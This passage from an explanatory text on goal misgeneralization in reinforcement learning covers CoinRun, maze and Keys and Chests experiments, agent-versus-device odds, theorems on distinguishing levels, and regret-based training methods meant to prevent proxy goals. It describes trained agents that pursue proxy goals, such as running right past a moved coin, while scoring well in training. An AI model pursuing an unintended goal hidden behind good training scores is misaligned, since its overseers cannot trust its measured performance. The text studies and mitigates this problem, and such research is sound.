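Koch and colleagues use the word "goal" in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is useful for predicting what it does. The goal doesn't have to be explicitly represented inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* takes a similar view and doesn't require the agent to have a "desire" for anything. It does require the agent to score close to the maximum on some non-trivial task in the new setting, which rules out describing random behavior as the pursuit of some odd goal.

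By this standard, it is fairly hard to tell whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or a habit. "It is trying to reach the right-hand end" and "it moves right and jumps over obstacles" predict nearly the same behavior in an ordinary level. The agent that ran through the wall fits the second description slightly better. The blind program used by Armstrong and colleagues is a pure habit. The trained agent clearly does more, because it responds to what is on the screen, but a habit can also include responses to saws and pits.

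The agent's behavior in Keys and Chests is harder to explain as a habit. The keys are in different places in each maze, so no single direction leads to them, and the agent leaves its route to fetch them. Assuming that it pursues keys predicts its path through a new maze much better than a short list of reactions to whatever is directly in front of it would.

### Measuring the difference

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into a calculation that was later used in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The paper calls a system an agent if it is best described by what it is trying to achieve, and a device if it is best described by how it reacts to its inputs.

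A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, since "turn on the heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. More surprisingly, a network that only reacts to its input can also count as an agent. Used alone, the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, picks a move from the current board without searching ahead. But describing its reactions would mean listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

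Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a gridworld with walls and four colored balloons. In the agent explanations, the system was trying to reach one of the balloons and occasionally made mistakes. In the device explanations, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was in the next cell. The odds below come from their published probabilities, with both explanations equally likely at the start.

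| Behavior | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wall-following system is the most relevant to CoinRun. It moves around without getting stuck, which a simple rule about turning explains better than a desire to avoid walls. The inefficient route to a balloon is still strong evidence of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would be unlikely to get there.

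The same formulas show when the habit explanation would win. Suppose a system walks 15 steps down a straight corridor to a dead end. For a device with four possible moves, the average probability of making the same move 15 times is

$$\frac{3!\,15!}{18!} = \frac{6}{16 \times 17 \times 18} \approx \frac{1}{800}$$

For an agent, the method averages over possible error rates, giving 15 correct moves a probability of 1/16. If any of 400 squares could have been the goal, the chance that it was the last square in the corridor is 1/400. The agent explanation therefore gives a probability of about 1 in 6,400, and the device explanation is favored by about 8 to 1.

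A winding path can reverse this result. A device that turns left at one wall and right at another that looks the same must be choosing partly at random, so it is less likely to follow that exact path. An agent heading for a particular square would make both turns to reach it. A typical CoinRun level is more like the corridor, with one main direction and a few kinds of obstacle, while Keys and Chests is more like the winding path.

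Koch and colleagues applied the method to a 20×20 gridworld, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. They tested it on four kinds of path, each of which they wrote themselves:

| Path | Location of the reward | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest route to a fixed square | That square | Normal behavior in training |
| Shortest route to the same fixed square | A random square | Goal misgeneralization |
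| Up to 50 random moves, then a memorized route if the system comes across it | The fixed square | Capability failure |
| Shortest route to the reward | A random square | Correct generalization |

The second kind of path is designed to meet both conditions for goal misgeneralization, which are a low reward and behavior that the agent explanation fits better. It uses the same route as the first kind and changes only the location of the reward. The memorized route in the third kind represents a system that can follow only one path.

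Because the researchers wrote these paths, the results can show that the definition separates the cases it is meant to separate, but not that a trained CoinRun or Keys and Chests agent meets it. Testing a trained agent would require working out the best way to play a Procgen game for every goal the agent might have, and finding a reasonable set of reactive policies to compare the agent with. In the gridworld, each goal is a square, and the shortest route to it is easy to find.

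The choice of reactive policies also affects the answer. The gridworld devices couldn't sense their own position, so they had no simple way to head for a fixed square. Devices that could sense it would make the device explanation more competitive. With no limit on computation, a device could contain a program that imitates an agent, so the device explanation would never be worse by more than the description length of that program. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's assumptions and call the result a subjective probability.

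Neither the calculation nor the Procgen experiments show how a network produces its behavior. Koch and colleagues drew much of their inspiration from work on learned optimizers, which are networks that search through possible actions for the ones that best meet some internal objective, but they state that their experiments don't demonstrate one. Their agents had no memory and saw one image at a time, so any search would have had to start from scratch at every step and finish within a single pass through the network. Learned reactions could produce the same run to the right-hand end.

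## Why more levels of the same kind leave the goal open, and which levels settle it

The CoinRun agent that ran past moved coins had never seen a moved coin in training, so seeking the coin had never earned it more reward than running to the right. Adding training levels can change that only if the two goals earn different rewards in some of them.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal definition of such levels. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, where $R$ is the reward for the intended goal, and let $\tilde R$ be a reward for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one:

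$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible intended return:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

In the cheese mazes, a level with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, because the fastest route to the corner is also the fastest route to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the level is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can take the fastest route to the corner and never touch the cheese. An exception is a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy then earns no reward and training there can't favor one goal over the other.

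The definition is met if at least one proxy-optimal policy does badly. If walls cut off the corner instead, no policy can reach it, so every policy is proxy-optimal, including one that fetches the cheese and one that stands still. Training in that maze penalizes standing still but not fetching the cheese.

Whether a level distinguishes two goals also depends on which goals you compare. A CoinRun level with a moved coin distinguishes reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end, but not from reaching any round yellow object if the coin is the only such object in the level.

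### Why the level count drops out

Suppose that all $n$ training levels have the coin at the end, and that a coin-seeker and a right-runner are equally good at dodging saws and clearing pits. They then earn the same return in each level $\theta_i$, so their averages are also the same:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V^R(\pi_{\text{coin}};\theta_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V^R(\pi_{\text{right}};\theta_i)$$

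This holds for 100 levels, 100,000 levels or an unlimited supply. It also holds for new test levels from the same generator, so the two agents have the same test score and the same generalization gap.

Adding levels from the standard generator rules out memorized routes, but no number of them can rule out running to the right, because that works in every level the generator can produce.

The available results fit this argument. Agents trained on 100,000 levels ignored coins that had been moved, and so did agents trained on almost 100 million levels, although the two experiments also used different algorithms and networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave their agents a new maze in every episode, and they point out that this training did not determine which of two unfamiliar objects an agent would prefer.

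### What the wrong goal costs

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels have moved coins, and both agents succeed in 98% of ordinary levels. In moved-coin levels, suppose the coin-seeker also succeeds 98% of the time, while the right-runner succeeds 55% of the time by bumping into the coin. The 55% is realistic because it is close to the score of the blind baseline program that Armstrong and colleagues used.

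The right-runner loses 43 percentage points in each moved-coin level on average, so its overall score is $0.43\alpha$ lower.

| Share of levels with moved coins | Coin-seeker (%) | Right-runner (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 97.96 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 98 | 97.14 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 98 | 93.7 | 4.3 |

An experimenter who looked only at the average score could easily miss the smaller differences. When Cobbe and colleagues repeated their CoinRun sweep five times with the IMPALA network, the 18 standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.08 to 2.24 points, depending on the number of training levels and whether the agent was scored on training or test levels. A difference of 0.04 is smaller than all 18. A difference of 0.86 is larger than 13 of them, so it would probably show up in an average over several runs, though not reliably in a comparison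 of two runs.

However, training updates the policy using individual episodes, not just the average score. If 0.1% of episodes have moved coins, an agent that plays 2 million episodes will play about 2,000 with moved coins. An agent that always runs right would fail about 900 of those. These failures do discourage running past the coin, but the other 99.9% of episodes reward running right just as much as before.

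### What approximate training permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of training levels, a share $\alpha$ of which are $C$-distinguishing, and let $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ be the distribution the agent faces afterward, where that share is a larger $\beta$. All other levels in both are non-distinguishing. Real training never finds the best policy, so they assume only that it finds one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

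Under Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that meets this standard in training,

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,$$

and yet pursues the proxy goal optimally after training, at a substantial cost to the intended one:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

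The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy goal in every level, and in distinguishing levels it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than $C$. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. The theorem assumes returns between 0 and 1, so the policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss across training levels is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. After training, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels, which gives the second inequality.

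The theorem also assumes that the number of levels is finite and that the policy can tell which level it is in. It shows that training might accept a policy that misgeneralizes, but it doesn't predict which of the acceptable policies training will find.

In CoinRun, the IMPALA agent trained on unlimited levels solved 98.3% of new ones, 1.7 points short of perfect. If we accept a shortfall of that size in training, $\varepsilon$ is roughly 0.017, and the theorem permits a misgeneralizing policy when up to 1.7% of levels are distinguishing. This limit assumes the worst case, in which the policy loses all reward in those levels. With the loss of 0.43 from the example above, an otherwise perfect right-runner would stay within the tolerance with up to about 4% distinguishing levels.

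### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by training agents that each saw a different share of levels with a randomly placed coin. They then measured how often each agent had a goal failure, meaning it missed a moved coin and ran to the end of the level.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the goal failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% result as preventing goal misgeneralization, but the further improvement suggests that 2% didn't eliminate it. By the rough calculation above, training with 2% could still produce an agent that simply runs right, so training did better than the theorem guarantees.

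Even the agents trained with no moved coins had fewer goal failures than the invisible-coin baseline, so they may not have ignored the coin completely.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how far the goal moved in Procgen's Maze game. During training, they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because even a small region makes the exact corner an unreliable guide to the cheese.

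A possible explanation is that placing the cheese within a small region near the upper right corner rules out one proxy goal but leaves a similar one. An agent that always goes to the corner itself would miss the cheese in many training mazes. An agent that goes to the upper right area and looks for cheese there would find it in almost all of them, but would still fail when the cheese was in the lower left.

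In the CoinRun replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level did well with coins anywhere in the level. The researchers chose the coin's horizontal position at random between a starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. They varied where this range started, repeated each setup ten times, and tested the agents over 1,000 episodes.

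In this training set, the coin could be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so about two thirds of the levels had a coin away from the end, a larger share than in the 2% experiment. But those coins were all close to the end, whereas in the 2% experiment they could be anywhere the agent could reach.

The layout of CoinRun may explain why the narrow range was enough there but not in Maze. The agent starts at the far left, so every coin is to its right. An agent that ran right until a coin came into view and then went to it would succeed wherever the coin was. In a maze, an agent that heads for one corner may never come near cheese in another corner. The CoinRun result therefore shows that the agents learned to go for coins they came across, but not that they would search or turn back for one.

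In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 25-step episodes overvalued shields. Longer episodes largely corrected this, without the experimenters having to move anything. Agents trained on 100-step episodes regularly experienced the period after the monsters had gone, when shields are useless, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew or suspected which feature the agent was relying on, and varied it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the main difficulty with using more varied training data is that any training set has many features that never change, and it is hard to anticipate which of them will matter later. An experimenter who had not thought of moving the coin could add many more levels, and none of them would help settle which goal the agent learns.

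### How small a share is too small

The CoinRun experiment didn't test shares between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered this range in three gridworld games modeled on the earlier Procgen experiments. In each, a mouse moves through a 13×13 grid with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained the agents with PPO and an IMPALA-based network for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents began to generalize well when the mix of levels stayed fixed during training.

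| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Their low scores there therefore mainly reflect the wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

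This version of Keys and Chests also fixes a weakness of the original experiment, in which the agent could open fewer chests in the test mazes than in the training mazes. In this version, the agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, because each maze has either three keys or three chests. A lower score in the test mazes is therefore better evidence that the agent wasted time on keys.

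The classification of levels is approximate. In about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese, the mouse can't reach the cheese, so the actual share of levels that distinguish the goals is slightly lower than the nominal share. In some Keys and Chests layouts, all the keys are on the way to the chests, so collecting them requires no detour.

These percentages are also specific to the setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives grids that mark where each kind of object is. The researchers gave it six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, to encourage it to rely on the dish. With a single grid for the dish, agents were somewhat robust even at very small percentages.

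Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best one and so reduce $\varepsilon$. At smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than 200 million steps with most of the methods described below.

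### Training against the worst levels

If distinguishing levels are rare, a training method could look for them and use them more often. The difficulty is that it doesn't know the proxy goal, so it can't recognize these levels directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose selecting levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the current policy gets there:

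$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A right-runner has almost no regret in ordinary levels and high regret in levels where it runs past a coin it could have reached. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary may choose the worst distribution of levels for that policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Under Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after training:

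$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear, because the adversary can choose distinguishing levels however rare they were originally. The proof is short. A policy that can tell which level it is in could play each one optimally, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution, including the one it faces after training. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

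The guarantee holds only if the levels the agent will face are among those the adversary can choose, and the training reward is correct in them. The adversary must also find the worst distribution. If it only comes within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the bound weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

The assumption that the policy can tell which level it is in doesn't hold in CoinRun, where the agent sees only the area around its character. Suppose two levels look the same up to a fork, and the coin is off the screen, along the upper path in one level and the lower path in the other. No policy can reliably take the right path in both, so some regret is unavoidable. If the unavoidable regret is high in the worst levels, the minimax objective gives the agent no reason to reduce its regret below that amount in easier levels. For such games, the paper adds to $\varepsilon$ the difference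 in unavoidable regret between the worst levels and the levels the agent will face.

Training on the levels where the agent gets the lowest return favors unsolvable levels, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. A method based on regret discards unsolvable levels because they have zero regret.

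### How regret-based selection finds rare levels

The experiments used two practical versions of the adversary. The first, robust prioritized level replay, generates new levels from the usual mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on stored levels. The second, ACCEL, does the same but also edits copies of stored levels, for example by moving a few walls, and keeps the copies with high regret.

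Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of 100,000 new CoinRun levels have moved coins and that an agent that just runs right misses 45 of them. All 45 levels would probably enter the store and make up about 1.1% of it, whereas all 100 moved-coin levels make up 0.1% of the new levels. The store would also contain ordinary levels that the agent had failed, but as the agent learned to solve those, their regret would fall and other levels would replace them. The levels with missed coins would stay until the agent learned to go for the coin.

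Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible return. The experiments use two estimates of it. One uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level, which works in any game. The other uses the true maximum, which the researchers could calculate in these small mazes. In Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

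In most cases, the adversary raised the share of distinguishing levels, and the agents generalized well at shares where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1% and some worked below that.

ACCEL with exact regret worked best. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. The paper's settings imply that a 200-million-step run would generate about 1.6 million new levels, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing at that share. ACCEL can edit each of these into many similar levels.

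Each of the other combinations failed below some share $\alpha$, even though $\alpha$ doesn't appear in Theorem 2. The theorem assumes an adversary that can choose any level, whereas replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced. The researchers also tested individual agents from Cheese in the Corner with the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, and found some positions where an otherwise good agent did badly.

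With no distinguishing levels, the standard edits couldn't help, because the researchers had designed them not to move the cheese away from the corner. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization in that case too. The method therefore doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal, but someone still has to provide a generator or an editor that can vary the relevant feature.

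### Where regret-based selection failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own best return. An agent is unlikely to play a key-rich maze well by chance, because it has to find three chests among ten tempting keys. Its best return so far can therefore be far below the true maximum. In a made-up example, the best possible return is 2.8, the agent usually gets 1.5, and its best so far is 1.6. The true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the agent seems to have little left to learn from the maze.

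ACCEL's level editing made this worse, since it could produce more of the levels that the faulty estimate scored highly. Replay without editing was less affected. ACCEL did well in the same game with exact regret, so the problem was the estimate, not selecting levels by regret.

This limits how far the results carry over to larger games. In CoinRun, the best return would be fairly easy to estimate, since an agent that runs right will sometimes reach a moved coin by accident, which shows that the level is solvable. In a game where success requires a long sequence of steps that the agent's current goal discourages, the agent may never discover that a higher return is possible. The regret-based methods also take about 80 minutes per run in the cheese games, compared with 40 for ordinary training.

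### Ten levels or two thousand

The share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one determines how much reward an agent loses in training by pursuing the wrong one, but the total number of levels may determine whether it can avoid that loss by memorizing. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, so moving the coin in 2% of them changed about 2,000 levels. In a training set of 500 levels, the same share would be only 10.

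| Training levels | Moved coins at 0.1% | Moved coins at 2% | Plays of each moved-coin level at 2% (rough) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 or 1 | 10 | 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 16 |

The last column assumes 200 million steps and about 128 steps per episode, the average implied by the original CoinRun sweep. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, the agent plays about 31,000 moved-coin episodes regardless of the total number of levels, but the number of levels they cover grows with that total.

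Agents in the CoinRun sweep memorized 100 levels, so an agent could easily memorize 10. An agent with 10 moved-coin levels could learn to run right everywhere except in those 10, where it would follow a memorized route to the coin. This would remove the 0.86-point penalty for running right in training. In new levels with moved coins, the agent would still run past the coin. With 2,000 moved-coin levels, memorizing all the exceptions would be much harder than learning to go to the coin.

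A larger $\alpha$ therefore does not guarantee good generalization. Training can permit a proxy goal when distinguishing levels are too rare to matter, as Theorem 1 describes. Memorization can also permit one, even when distinguishing levels appear often in training, if there are only a few different ones and the agent later faces others.

It is also possible that 10 levels would be enough. The agent would already have learned from the other 490 how to run and jump, and might only need to learn that coins are worth a detour. If the network already detects coins, going to the coin could be easier to learn than 10 separate routes. ACCEL succeeded with very few original distinguishing levels, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because it turned them into many variants.

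Having many distinguishing levels doesn't seem to be enough if their share is very low. In Cheese in the Corner, the agents trained on new levels throughout, so at a share of 1% they would have seen roughly 16,000 different mazes with moved cheese, and they still misgeneralized. That is about eight times the number of moved-coin levels in the 2% CoinRun experiment, though the games are too different for a direct comparison.

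A limited search found no experiment that varies both the level count and the share of distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues varied that share at a fixed level count, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied it with an unlimited supply of levels. The CoinRun and Procgen sweeps varied the level count with no moved coins.

Such an experiment could use CoinRun agents trained on 500, 10,000 and 100,000 levels, with the coin moved in 0.1%, 2% and 10% of them. The most informative comparison would be between the moved-coin levels used in training and new moved-coin levels. An agent that had learned to go to the coin would do well in both, while one that had memorized exceptions would collect the coin in the training levels but do no better in the new ones than if the coin were invisible. The experimenters would also need to test each agent on new levels with the coin in its usual place, because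 agents trained on 500 levels fail about a fifth of those for lack of skill.

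## What decides the goal when training leaves it open, and whether width matters

When no training level distinguishes two goals, the reward can't favor either, but a trained agent still behaves in a particular way when the coin moves. As *Goal Misgeneralization* explains, many settings of a network's weights can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which settings training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training process to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the training data equally well.

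### Why training might favor a proxy

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal. A proxy can be easier because it depends on simpler features, or because the agent achieves it more often and so gets more feedback. In Keys and Chests, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it collects keys sooner than it opens chests, and at least as often. In CoinRun, moving right is a good action on nearly every screen, while the coin is visible only near the end.

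*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that training is more likely to produce simple goals because they require fewer weights to have particular values. If networks had only three weights, those pursuing a given goal would form a plane if the goal fixed one weight, and a line if it fixed two. The plane takes up far more of the space of possible networks, so training is more likely to end there. The conjecture is hard to test because nobody can yet count how many weights a goal like "reach the coin" fixes in a real network.

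A small lead at the start of training may also decide the outcome. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze an agent that is a mixture of fixed policies. It uses policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, which is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and training adjusts the numbers $\eta_i$ to raise the average reward $\bar R$. If policy $i$ earns $r_i$ on average, then

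$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the difference $r_i - \bar R$ is the same for both, but the one with the larger $w_i$ gains faster, so its lead keeps growing.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an untrained agent runs right 2% of the time, seeks the coin 1% of the time and follows a policy that earns no reward the other 97%. By the time training has reduced the unrewarded policy to 4%, the agent runs right about 92% of the time and seeks the coin less than 4% of the time. The ratio of running right to seeking the coin has grown from 2:1 to about 25:1, even though the two policies always earned the same reward.

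The lead grows only while the agent is still improving. Once the agent no longer uses the useless policy, both remaining policies earn exactly the average reward, so their probabilities stop changing. The model also starts with complete policies, whereas a real CoinRun agent has to learn how to play and what to aim for at the same time. The model shows how one of two equally rewarded goals can extend an early lead, but it doesn't predict which goal will have that lead.

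### Color, shape and the random seed

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the proxy is a direction or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a Maze experiment in which location couldn't be a proxy because the goal, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random position. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem, which matched the training goal's color, and a red line, which matched its shape. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

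In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with the test behind this apparent bias toward color. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to the 64×64 image the agent sees. Shrinking made the red line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many of the tests the agent could not have seen the line.

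Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, clearly visible objects and no dead ends. A training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects. A competent agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play. Agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to a visible one, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

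The first 100 agents mostly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But many of them preferred the line when it was green.

The proposed explanation depends on how the agent receives color. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The table shows which grids each object is visible in against a black background.

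| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on the green channel, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it sees. This choice can be mistaken for a preference for yellow over lines. When the line is green, the same agent can see both objects. The green channel alone would give it no reason to prefer either, so if it goes to the line, shape must also affect its choice.

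Red and green lines gave different results on the game's usual textured backgrounds, probably because the textures contain unequal amounts of red and green. The difference mostly disappeared when Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. Among those agents, how often an agent chose a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

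The other 44% is a large share, and one result doesn't fit at all. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful. When given a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in that channel, the agents split about evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected them to keep to the line and could not explain why they didn't.

The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Yet some preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. Both kinds took efficient routes, and their training scores would not have distinguished them.

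To look for rarer behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing well. Several others were unusual in different ways, including one that did worse than random play when both lines were visible in only a single channel.

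Agent-439's preference is unlikely to be noise, because each pair was tested on 1,000 levels. It is much less certain how common such agents are. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, and the researchers had searched a large table of results for oddities. An experiment with the three to five repeats usual on Procgen would almost certainly miss an agent like this.

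### Goals learned one after another

An agent's history includes its earlier training as well as its random seed. Brown and Young studied how that training affects the goals an agent pursues later. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, in an 8×8 maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers tested all 108 agents in 276 environments, one for each possible pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had colors or shapes the agents had never seen.

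Because training didn't settle these choices, they could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent, and assumed that the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If choices follow such scores, then an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds must also prefer crosses to diamonds. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near ties, they were right in 89.7% of cases about which object the agent would choose more often. This average covers 298 agents because it includes others that trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have.

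Shape usually mattered more than color. Brown and Young estimated how strongly each feature drives generalization, and got 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for pluses and rings, and 3.5 for diamonds. Blue and red scored 4.8 and 4.5, and black, the color of the walls, scored 1.6. An agent trained on a red cross therefore went to crosses more than to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond went to red objects more than to diamonds.

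Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

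A simple model reproduces these patterns. It gives each feature a value, adds up the values of an object's features, and assumes that training raises them until the total for the goal reaches a target $c$. If every feature is equally easy to learn and $\phi$ lists the goal's features, training changes the values from $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{c - \phi\cdot w_0}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

The table applies this formula with a target of 1 and all values starting at zero.

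| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins. The total is then 0.5 short of the target, so red and cross each gain 0.25. The second stage doesn't lower the value of diamonds because its mazes contain none.

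In Brown and Young's full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Its prediction error on training histories it had not been fitted to was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the latest goal had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. The order of the stages matters less, since a version that left it out had an error of 0.155.

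Something similar might happen within a single CoinRun training run. Once the agent earns nearly all the available reward by running right, it has little to gain from learning about the coin. This is a conjecture, because the maze experiments changed the goal between stages and CoinRun training doesn't.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the preferences of any single agent could be partly due to chance. The broad patterns are more reliable because they come from many agents with different combinations of colors and shapes.

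### Why one study found color and the other shape

The two studies seem to disagree about whether color or shape matters more, but they tested the question under different conditions. In the original gem experiment, objects in the largest mazes were only a few pixels across, so their shapes were hard to make out. Brown and Young's agents saw each object in a 16×16-pixel square.

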